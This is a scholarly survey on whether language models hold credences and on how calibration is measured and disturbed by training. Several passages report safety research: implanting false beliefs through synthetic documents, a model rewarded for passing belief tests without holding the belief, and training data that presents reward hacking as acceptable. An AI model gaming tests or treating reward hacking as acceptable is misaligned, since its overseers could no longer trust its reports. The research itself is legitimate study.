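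If the problem is recall, however, more documents about the woman may be unnecessary, and the 3% understates what the model has learned. A researcher who wants to know the model's credence in 12 March then has to decide whether the 3% or the 90% is the better measure, or whether the model has a single credence at all.

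## Whether a language model has credences

The 3% and the 90% may be two measurements of a single credence, one of them wrong, or the model may have two conflicting credences, or none. Which description is right depends partly on what a credence is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Credences as causes and as summaries of choices

Mentalists think a credence is a real mental state that, together with an agent's desires, causes what the agent does. On this view, a woman takes an umbrella because she is fairly confident that it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. Behaviourists think credences only summarise a pattern of choices. Keeling and Street connect behaviourism with the decision theory of Leonard Savage, who proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it had one particular set of credences and were maximising expected utility.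 One of these conditions is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

A researcher could measure a behaviourist credence in 12 March by offering the model two bets with the same prize. One bet pays out if the woman was born on 12 March, and the other pays out if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If the model chooses the birthday bet when two balls are red and the urn bet when four are red, its credence lies between 2% and 4%. The method only works if the model prefers winning to losing and chooses consistently. If its choice between the same two bets changed with the wording, no single credence would fit its behaviour.

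A mentalist would look for a state inside the network that carries the model's degree of confidence in the date. That state should influence how the model answers questions about the birthday, how it bets, and whether it corrects a user who gives another date. The state could consist of numbers on a chip instead of activity in neurons. Keeling and Street add that it need not be conscious, because one can think the right computations are enough for credences without thinking they are enough for experience.

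### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers who write about a model's confidence generally mean it literally. They consider two other readings. The first, that "confidence" is shorthand for token probabilities, would limit it to claims about which token comes next, but researchers also write about models' confidence in claims about the world. The second, that researchers only mean they can get useful, calibrated numbers out of a model, does not fit their stated aim of building models that report their own confidence honestly. Stephanie Lin and her co-authors warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes little sense unless the model could have some confidence of its own, which the imitation would hide.

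Keeling and Street also think that researchers mean credences in the mentalist sense. Researchers offer stated confidence and answer frequency as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would need consistent choices. But usage varies. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses "believes a fact" to mean "behaves as if it believes the fact". What researchers mean also cannot show that models have credences. If models have none, every literal report of a model's credence is false, however careful the measurement.

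### From abilities to credences

A model's own reports are weak evidence that it has credences, because it learned to imitate people who talk about their confidence. Keeling and Street find it more promising to infer credences from what models can do. One version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Some models can move through a simulated environment with commands such as "move left", and then describe its layout.
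2. Internal states that carry degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability.
3. No other explanation is as good.
4. Therefore, the models probably have such states, which are credences.

Keeling and Street accept that credences are a possible explanation but doubt the third premise, because the model might instead have learned statistical patterns in language that let it predict the right words in such tasks. They note that probes can distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance, but this doesn't establish credences either. A probe would also succeed if the model had something like desires that happened to be stronger for true claims. And even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

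Their metaphysical claim is therefore that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences. Their epistemic claim is that the usual techniques may not measure a model's credences accurately even if it has them.

Statistical patterns are an alternative explanation to credences only if the patterns are shallow. A model that had absorbed enough patterns to describe the layout after any new route might have to keep track of the layout itself. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that models do form such representations. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers used probes on the model's internal activity to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also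 played just as well after an opening move left out of its training, so it had not merely memorised games. Other researchers have since suggested that it chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles.

Sceptics object that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text describes. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing shapes the model. They also point out that many models now process images. The objection seems especially weak for historical dates, which people also learn mostly from text.

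Another objection is that models only memorise answers and extend them with shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein answer with evidence that models generalise. In an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, a network first memorised a set of arithmetic problems and later learned a general method that also solved new ones. But this reply does not help with an obscure birthday, which a model can only memorise because no general method yields the date. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a model represents a memorised fact if representation requires only carrying information, but not if it also requires reasoning. The answer for such facts depends on whether the model uses them in other contexts after memorising them.

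### Whether a base model's states answer to truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that models may represent the world, but argue that base models still have no beliefs. Beliefs have truth as their standard of correctness, so someone who falsely believes he is the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who merely imagines it has not. They argue that the states inside a base model have a different standard. Training adjusts these states to predict text, so a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse.

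One might object that an accurate picture of the world helps a model predict text. Hofweber and his co-authors reply that accuracy would then be only a means to prediction. If a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, a model that used it would be working as it should.

This argument may prove too much, because it would also imply that people have no beliefs. Natural selection favoured brains that helped people survive and have children, and accurate beliefs mattered only as a means to those ends. *Can AI systems have free will? (2026)* quotes a related point from Levinstein and Herrmann. Playing board games, investing and getting from Prague to Toronto lead people to form accurate beliefs, and predicting tokens might lead a model to do the same.

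A defender could reply that evolution gave perception and memory the narrower job of being accurate, because they helped people survive by being accurate. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a theory of this kind, in which toads have states that represent small, dark, moving objects because responding to such objects helped toads catch flies. But training could give parts of a network narrower jobs in the same way. If a state in Othello-GPT has the job of tracking the board, it does that job badly when it records a white square as black.

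The argument is stronger where what people write differs from what is true. To predict what people write about blood type and personality, a base model must track what people say, because a state that tracked only the truth would predict worse. A model that also had to predict medical journals would do best by tracking both. For the birthday in the obituary, what people write is almost always true, so training could hardly have favoured tracking what people say over tracking the truth, or the reverse.

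Hofweber and his co-authors allow that some models may have beliefs. They think that when post-training rewards truthful answers, truth can become part of the standard for the model's internal states. They suggest that a camera, or a corpus that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. However, they acknowledge that human raters reward answers the raters believe are true. If truth is only a means to prediction in a base model, it could equally be only a means to the raters' approval in an assistant, and it is hard to see why only the first would rule out beliefs.

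### Credence from yes and no

Hofweber and his co-authors then propose a way to get credences from token probabilities. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", and does the same for all the ways to disagree. The credence is the share of agreement:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose we ask a model whether the woman was born on 12 March. It gives a probability of 0.06 to agreeing, 0.54 to disagreeing, and the remaining 0.40 to replies such as "I can't discuss private individuals". Its credence is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.54), or 10%. The formula leaves out evasions because they may have nothing to do with what the model believes. It also leaves out answers such as "I am quite sure" because they describe the model's confidence, and a researcher may want to compare those descriptions with the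 credence.

The result is well defined for any model and any claim, but that does not make it a credence in the mentalist sense. It describes how the model would answer one question. A mentalist would also want to know whether the state behind that answer affects anything else the model does. Hofweber and his co-authors say their definition covers only beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, and would not work for a model that lies.

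The definition does not guarantee that credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms. A model could have a credence of 0.6 that the woman was born on 12 March and also 0.6 that she was not. Hofweber and his co-authors think this would be a failing in a model trained towards truthfulness, and they borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Each credence is scored by its squared distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Whichever claim is true, the pair scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.50, which is closer to the truth. For any incoherent credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every case.

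They reach a different conclusion about conditionalization, because they think training changes a model from outside and it is unclear what would count as evidence for the model itself. If so, the rule doesn't apply to training, and a model that has been trained on the obituary and still gives 12 March only 3% has not broken it. The ideal Bayesian agent is still a benchmark for how much information the model has lost. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models do adapt to information in a prompt, so they respond to evidence after training in at least one sense.

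### The network, the conversation and the assistant

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a model has beliefs only if it represents the world and is disposed to act in ways that beliefs and desires would explain. They discuss interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them best explains its behaviour. Software agents built on language models now provide some evidence of such behaviour. They break a programming task into steps, test their code and revise plans that fail, and it is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and wants to achieve. But users set the agent's goals, and an agent without lasting memory starts each session afresh.

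Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. A slight change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs to the model. They suggest two replies: the model may have stable beliefs and goals but not always say what it believes, or each conversation may produce a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. The second reply makes incoherence very hard to detect, because if the model gives 12 March a high probability in one conversation and a low one in another, two agents have disagreed without either being incoherent.

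It matters what is supposed to hold the credence, and one candidate is the network, whose parameters stay the same between conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the parameters could hold standing beliefs, and that the activity a prompt triggers could hold the beliefs in use at that moment. However, the network can produce text in many voices. If a prompt begins a column by a careless gossip writer, the network may assign a high probability to a wrong birthday, because that probability measures how likely the writer is to give that date.

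The credences could also belong to the assistant, the character that post-training teaches the network to produce. In that case, the 3% the model gives when answering a question is better evidence of the credence than the 90% it gives when completing the obituary, because there it is predicting a journalist's words. But the same parameters produce both numbers. If the model can use the date only when it continues a newspaper article, the network has stored something the assistant can't act on. A mentalist could accept this and say that the assistant has little confidence about the birthday even though the network contains information about it.

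A larger system containing a language model might also hold beliefs. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* argues that language agents, programs that combine a language model with beliefs and plans written in ordinary sentences, have beliefs on many philosophical accounts. An agent whose notes contained the woman's birthday might have a belief about it. But that belief would rest on the notes, so it would be little evidence of what the language model had retained from training.

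### Implanted facts as a test

If a credence is a state that guides many kinds of behaviour, changing it should change them all. One test of this comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained a separate model on false documents for each of 24 falsehoods. They compared this training with two alternatives, a persuasive prompt and a direct edit of the parameters that store a fact.

One falsehood was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use it in other tasks, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The trained models generally used plausible falsehoods in such tasks, and the false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Falsehoods introduced by persuasive prompts also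 carried over well, but those introduced by direct edits to the model did not.

Models trained on paraphrases of a single text did about as well on direct questions about a claim as models trained on the same number of varied documents (40,000), but much worse on indirect questions. A model can thus learn to state a claim without connecting it to much else. A birthday that appears in one obituary would presumably have even fewer connections.

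The trained models also kept the implanted claims through most challenges. When another model argued against the claims over four turns, the trained models mostly kept defending them and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. The researchers also implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference, and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Models given the claim only in a prompt often abandoned it when challenged. So did models told to pretend that it was true, which suggests that the trained models were not just pretending.

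But firmness is not clearly a sign of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if whoever holds it can revise it in response to strong contrary evidence. Slocum and his co-authors put a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the effect of training only for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked about them directly, but they had still learned the more plausible claims, whereas a reader with perfect recall would have discounted the documents.

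Most of these tests count how many answers agree with the falsehood, so they are weak evidence about degrees of confidence. For better evidence, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training. This probability predicted how well the training would work, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The result fits a model that holds some claims more firmly than others, since a firm credence should be harder to change, but it also fits a model that simply finds some sentences easier to learn.

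The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses a probe to estimate the credences of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after training on each of three falsehoods. The table also shows the average credences for 20 claims that each falsehood should make more likely, such as a change to school textbooks after the discovery of a planet, and for the negations of such claims.

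| Implanted falsehood | The falsehood itself | Claims it should make more likely | Negations of such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| A new dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| The results of mathematical expressions depend on location | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

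The probe's estimate for the falsehood rose every time, but its estimates for related claims rose only in the third case. The estimates also became less coherent. For an agent that obeys the probability axioms, the average for a set of claims and the average for their negations add up to 1. Here the sums were 0.87 to 0.98 before training and 0.80 to 0.88 afterwards. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates for related claims rose in all three cases, though those for unrelated claims shifted too. The models and sets of claims are small, and an imperfect probe may account for some of the incoherence.

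*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to make a model believe falsehoods without training a new model for each one. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about new false claims, the share of answers that followed the claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. But when challenged, the model gave up these claims more easily than models trained on documents about a single claim. The 0.86 is a share of answers across many claims, not a credence of 0.86 in any one of them. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for following the claim without mentioning the prompt, but they warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, since a model can learn to pass a test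 for belief without holding the belief.

In two other experiments, synthetic documents changed what models said but had less effect beyond that. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' answers to direct questions about these subjects but not their behaviour in later tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did influence behaviour in a later task, so stated preferences carried over to behaviour more readily than beliefs implanted through documents. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents to a model's training that presented reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The resulting models described reward hacking favourably. The researchers hoped the documents would also stop models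 that later learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned more broadly, as an instruction during that later training can, but the documents did not have this effect.

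## Calibration: what it measures and why it does not prevent false answers

Researchers can compare a model's confidence with the truth whether or not that confidence is a credence. They need only a set of claims, the model's confidence in each as a number from 0 to 1, and a record of which claims are true. Kalai and Vempala trace the idea of calibration to a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster giving the chance of rain.

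### Calibration error and the Brier score

A set of confidences is perfectly calibrated if, for every number x that occurs in it, a share x of the claims held at x are true. Few real sets contain enough claims at exactly 0.7 to check this, so researchers sort claims into bins of similar confidence, often ten. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

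expected calibration error = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, and answers 40 more with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 28 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in both bins, so the calibration error is 0.1. But the model's average confidence over all 100 questions is 0.78, and it gets 76 right. A researcher who put all the answers in one bin would report an error of only 0.02.

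The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and truth, the same distance that Joyce's argument for coherence relies on:

Brier score = average of (confidence − truth)², where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's actual credence gives the best expected score. If a person's credence is 0.7 and she reports r, her expected score is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r². This is lowest at r = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, her expected score is 0.30.

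### Calibrated but uninformed

Suppose a corpus settles the answers to 100 questions. A reader with perfect recall gives every answer a credence of 1.0 (rounded up from near certainty to simplify the arithmetic) and gets all 100 right. A model gives every answer a credence of 0.7 and gets 70 right. The table adds two other models that also get 70 right. One is certain of 40 answers and has an even chance on each of the other 60, and the other is certain of all 100.

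| Who answers | Confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-recall reader | 1.0 on all | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with uniform confidence | 0.7 on all | 70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Model that can tell its answers apart | 1.0 on 40, 0.5 on 60 | 70 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident model | 1.0 on all | 70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score separates all four because it combines two quantities. If every claim in a bin has the same confidence, the score equals the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus the average of a(1 − a), where a is the share of true claims in a bin. The second quantity is zero only if each bin is entirely true or entirely false. It measures how well the confidences sort true claims from false ones, which calibration error does not measure. The model in the earlier example, with a calibration error of 0.1, has a Brier score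 of 0.19, slightly better than the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated model that assigns 0.7 to every claim.

Kalai and Vempala give the extreme case of a forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day, the yearly average. She is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Calibration is not enough for a settled claim, because the corpus supports near certainty. On such claims, the Brier score measures how far a model falls short of a reader of the corpus. The model that gives every answer a credence of 0.7 can't close this gap by claiming certainty, which would worsen its score from 0.21 to 0.30. It would have to learn more, recall more, or identify which of its answers are correct.

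Calibration also doesn't determine whether a model should answer a question. If the model with uniform confidence answers all 100 questions, it gives 30 false answers, and a test that gives no marks for "I don't know" rewards it for answering every question. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would score 0, so a model could expect to gain points by answering only when its confidence is above t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with a confidence of 0.7 should expect to lose 2 points by answering and would do better to abstain.

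### Which claims count

Calibration is measured over a set of claims and can change when the set changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 40 about capitals and 60 about birthdays, and assigns each answer a credence of 0.7. It gets all the capitals and half the birthdays right, so 70 of its answers are correct and its calibration error over the whole set is zero. But it is underconfident by 0.3 on capitals and overconfident by 0.2 on birthdays. Similarly, a model that is calibrated on general trivia may be badly calibrated on rare facts.

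Measured calibration also depends on whether confidence is assessed for a whole answer or for each fact in it. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for long answers from five models, each containing many facts. On one set of open-ended questions, when the models stated their confidence, calibration errors for whole answers were between 0.09 and 0.14. For separate facts, they ranged from 0.09 for GPT-3.5 to 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Confidence in a whole answer tended to resemble confidence in its most certain fact, which could hide doubts about the rest.

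Yuan and co-authors tested five models, all now old, and conclude that judging separate facts is a stricter test than judging whole answers. Their results support this only in part, because on a second set of questions the calibration errors for facts were about the same as for whole answers, and often slightly smaller. Their measure also counts a true but irrelevant fact as partly wrong. And it averages over the facts in an answer before comparing confidence with accuracy, so too much confidence in one fact can cancel out too little in another.

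The Brier score also depends on which claims are scored. Take the model that gives its favoured date for each birthday 3% and is right 3% of the time. If a researcher scores only the favoured dates, its Brier score is 0.029, which looks excellent because the model gives these dates a low probability and they are usually wrong. The ideal agent that gives the printed date 99% scores 0.010. The scores show how little the model knows only if the researcher adds up the squared distances for all 365 dates. If the model and the agent each spread their remaining probability evenly, the model then scores about 0.997 and the agent about 0.020.

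### What a coherent Bayesian expects

An agent whose credences obey the probability axioms expects to be calibrated. If she has a credence of 0.7 in each of 100 claims, the expected number of true claims, by her own credences, is 70. But she need not be confident that the number will be close to 70. Suppose 100 birthdays come from a single register, and she thinks there is a 90% chance they are all right and a 10% chance the clerk entered every date a day late. Her credence in each date is 0.9, so the expected number of correct dates is 90, but she is certain the actual number is either 100 or 0.

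In his 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proved a stronger result for a forecaster who learns the outcome of each forecast before making the next. If she is coherent and updates by conditionalization, she must be certain that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any infinite series of forecasts she selects using only what she knew at the time, such as her forecasts for days after rain. In the register example, one check would tell her whether the clerk had made the mistake, and she would then move her credence in each of the other 99 dates to 1 or 0 and be right about all of them.

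The theorem shows only what a coherent forecaster must believe about her own forecasts. A forecaster with a badly mistaken picture of the weather is just as certain of being calibrated as one with an accurate picture. Dawid himself thought this damaged the theory of coherence, because sensible people take a poor record as a reason to doubt their calibration, but a coherent forecaster can't doubt that she will be calibrated in the long run.

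David Oakes showed in 1985 that no fixed forecasting rule is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. If it rains on exactly the days when the rule gives rain a probability below 0.5, the rule is badly miscalibrated, because rain follows every low forecast and never follows a high one. Real weather doesn't depend on forecasts in this way, but coherence alone cannot rule out such a sequence.

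Dawid's theorem gives little reason to expect calibration from a language model, because a model usually answers test questions without learning the results in between, and its credences, if it has any, may not be coherent. Miscalibration also would not show that an agent had reasoned badly, since its sources might all have copied the same errors.

### Copying a calibrated speaker

A model's numbers could be calibrated without coming from any confidence of its own. This is why Lin and her co-authors warn about models that imitate a calibrated person. Keeling and Street quote a similar remark from Amanda Askell and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that a model should do more than imitate the answers of a seemingly humble and honest expert.

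A genealogist might post birthdays on a forum, mark each one "90% sure" or "60% sure", and be right at those rates. A model that had memorised her posts could reproduce both the dates and the percentages. Its stated confidence would be calibrated even if nothing inside the model represented a degree of confidence about the birthdays.

The objection is weaker if the model copies how the genealogist talks but supplies its own dates. Calibration compares confidence with the model's own accuracy, so a model whose answers come with 90% confidence but are right 3% of the time is badly calibrated. To be calibrated about people she never mentioned, the model would need some information about how reliable its answers are.

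A model's confidence can be calibrated but still crude. The model might have learned only that questions about capitals are easy and questions about birthdays are hard, and state its typical accuracy for each kind. It would then be calibrated on both kinds but could not tell whether a particular answer was right. Researchers can test for this by checking whether, among birthday questions alone, right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

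### Why a calibrated base model states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala's lower limit on false statements starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her collection. The chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she has not caught is about 20%, the share of her butterflies whose species appears only once. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Turing's. It works because if she set aside each butterfly in turn and looked for its species among the other 99, she would fail to find it for exactly those 20.

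Kalai and Vempala apply the method to facts in documents. They assume ideal training data, in which every document is true and contains at most one fact. They consider only arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. If 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears in no other, the argument runs as follows:

1. About 20% of new documents from the same source would contain facts missing from the training data.
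2. A calibrated model gives statements outside its training data about the same total probability, 20%.
3. The model cannot tell which of these statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones.
4. Therefore, the model makes false statements about 20% of the time.

The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know". It uses the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once divided by the number of training examples. Suppose ten examples give Einstein's birthday six times, a second person's twice, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, although half of the four people are singletons. With a probability of at least 99%, the theorem guarantees that

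error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, W is 364. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 0.2 and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the limit is

0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18

A calibrated model must therefore give a wrong date at least about 18% of the time, if the birthday questions people ask are distributed like those in the training examples. This minimum could not be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model would err at most about 20.1% of the time.

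A model can make all of these errors without getting wrong any birthday that appears in its training data. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it was trained on. When a fifth of the documents contain singletons, it spreads 80% of its probability over the memorised facts and 20% over all other statements. Its false statements are all about things its training data did not establish. This model would memorise the birthday in the obituary as well as Einstein's, so the theorem does not explain why a real model might give the obituary birthday a probability of only 3%.

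Kalai and Vempala draw a similar conclusion about language models' well-known tendency to invent references to books and articles. They see no statistical reason for it, because most publications probably appear in the training data several times. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

### Calibrated to what?

Calibration has a different meaning in these theorems than in the Brier and calibration-error examples. Kalai and Vempala compare the probability that a model produces a statement with how often the statement occurs in natural text. If one document in a million gives Einstein's birthday, a model that matches the text exactly includes it in about one in a million of the documents it generates. That rate does not measure the model's confidence in the date.

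Checking calibration in this sense means grouping the statements to which the model gives equal probability and comparing that probability with their average frequency in text. A model that gave every possible statement the same probability would pass, because all statements would fall into one group with the right average, but almost everything it produced would be false. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard becomes more demanding as the groups become smaller, until the model must match the frequency of every statement.

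The 2025 version has a weaker requirement. Its δ is the difference between how often the model gives certain responses and how often they occur in the training distribution, counting only responses that the model gives with more than a certain probability (1/364 in the birthday case). A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows this because the model's δ is large, since it gives that response every time although the training examples often contain a date.

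A reader with perfect recall could be calibrated in the ordinary sense and never state a falsehood. If asked about a birthday the corpus doesn't mention, she would give each date a probability of 1/365 and say she didn't know. She would violate only Kalai and Vempala's kind of calibration, because she would produce new birthdays less often than they occur in text. Their theorem therefore applies to models that generate text in realistic proportions, and does not show that calibrated confidence leads to false answers.

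In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) trace the unavoidable falsehoods in Kalai and Vempala's framework to innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. All the training data in this framework are true, so a model can state a falsehood only by innovating. A model that innovates will almost certainly give some probability to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, and more training data alone would not prevent this. Miscalibration helps avoid falsehoods only if it keeps the model closer to its training data.

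This conclusion depends on the premise that a model can't tell true statements from false ones outside its training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume that some untested statements are much more plausible than others, which is more realistic for science. If the plausible candidates a model proposes are true with average probability γ, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each false candidate, or one for one when γ is a half. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, training sets with more singletons led to more correct predictions of results that postdated the models' training. In this scheme, claims that the training data make nearly certain count as already observed even if no document states them, so a model isn't forced to make errors on claims settled only by inference either.

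### Experiments with singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the previous item alone, and trained them on 10,000 statements about real films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of singletons by changing how often statements were repeated. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% figure is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose, which lowered the minimum share of false statements that the theorem allows.

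Many of these errors probably had little to do with missing facts. A bigram model no longer uses the film's title once it has produced the director's name, so it can easily attach the wrong genre or year even to a film in its training data. Miao and Kearns found that models that used more of the preceding text made fewer false statements, though the overall pattern was the same.

They then trained four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies with details such as a birth date, hometown and employer. The share of singletons in the training sets ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster and made fewer false statements. This fits the theorem, but it also fits the simpler explanation that models remember facts that are repeated in training. Because the training sets were all the same size, those with fewer singletons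 had more repetition, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples. In the bigram models, counting 312 statements (about 6% of the data) one extra time halved the rate of false statements in some cases. In the smaller T5 model, trained on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training reduced the rate of false statements by roughly 40%.

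The best time for repetition differed between types of model. Repetition late in training reduced false statements in the T5 models but increased them in the GPT-2 models, which have the decoder-only design of most current language models. For GPT-2, repetition helped only at the start of training, when it reduced false statements by 8% to 10%. The 40% figure therefore comes from the T5 models, which are less like those in use today.

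Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated examples, so that it generates familiar facts more often and uncertain ones less often. They warn that it may then bring up the familiar facts too often. This shift would reduce false statements without teaching the model anything about the other people in its training data. Their second measure supports this explanation. They prompted the T5 model with the start of a fact, such as a person's name and the words "birthday is", and checked its most likely completion. After the repetition, the error rate on these prompts dipped slightly and then stayed near its earlier level, whereas it kept falling slowly in a model trained without repetition. For settled claims, the prompted test is more relevant, because a user who asks for a particular person's birthday doesn't let the model choose someone it knows better.

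## How training creates and disturbs calibration

The next-token loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, which explains why a base model might be calibrated about a single token, such as the letter that answers a multiple-choice question. Calibration about whole answers is harder to explain, because a model can name the capital of France by writing "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the loss doesn't treat these as the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation of why base models are calibrated about answers anyway, and why later training often undoes that calibration.

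### Grouping answers by meaning

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and group the responses that mean the same thing. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and it counts as right if that group has the correct answer. If 35 of 50 responses give 12 March, in various wordings, the model's confidence in that date is 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7.

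This definition covers only the model's most probable answer, so a calibrated model might still distribute the other 30% badly. Nakkiran and his co-authors think a model can't be expected to be calibrated about every possible answer at once, because there are too many answers for it to learn all the necessary corrections.

### Why miscalibration raises the loss

Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss without learning any new facts. On each of these questions, it would multiply the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by 6/7, and the probability of every other response by 4/3. The favourite answer would then have a probability of 0.6. The relative probabilities of different wordings of an answer would stay the same, so only one part of the average loss would change:

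before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

A similar improvement is available whenever confidence and accuracy differ. Suppose we multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite answer by e^τ, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For questions at one level of confidence, the slope of the average loss at τ = 0 is

slope = confidence − accuracy

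In the example the slope is 0.1, so making τ slightly negative lowers the loss. The slope is zero only if the model is calibrated at that level, and then no value of τ lowers the loss. A model is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment from a given family would lower its loss. For this family, a model is locally loss-optimal exactly when it is calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues use a similar argument for δ, the measure of miscalibration in their theorem about singletons. They show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss as the probabilities of all responses above a certain threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss.

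These adjustments depend only on the model's confidence and its usual accuracy at that level. A model that gives 12 March a probability of 3% could lower its loss on the obituary much more by raising that figure to 99%, but only if it had learned the date. Training can therefore make a model calibrated about birthdays it hasn't learned.

### One proof and two conjectures

The full explanation has three steps:

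1. A model is calibrated about its favourite answers if and only if no reweighting of them, based on its confidence, would lower its loss.
2. Training a base model removes any such opportunity to lower the loss, provided the model can easily learn the adjustment.
3. The model can easily learn the adjustment if it can predict, before it starts writing, how its own answers will be spread.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the first step. The second is a conjecture, supported by an earlier theorem about a simpler case. The theorem shows that if small networks can carry out a set of adjustments, those adjustments would barely reduce the loss of the lowest-loss network in a somewhat larger class. It does not establish that training a real language model finds such a network.

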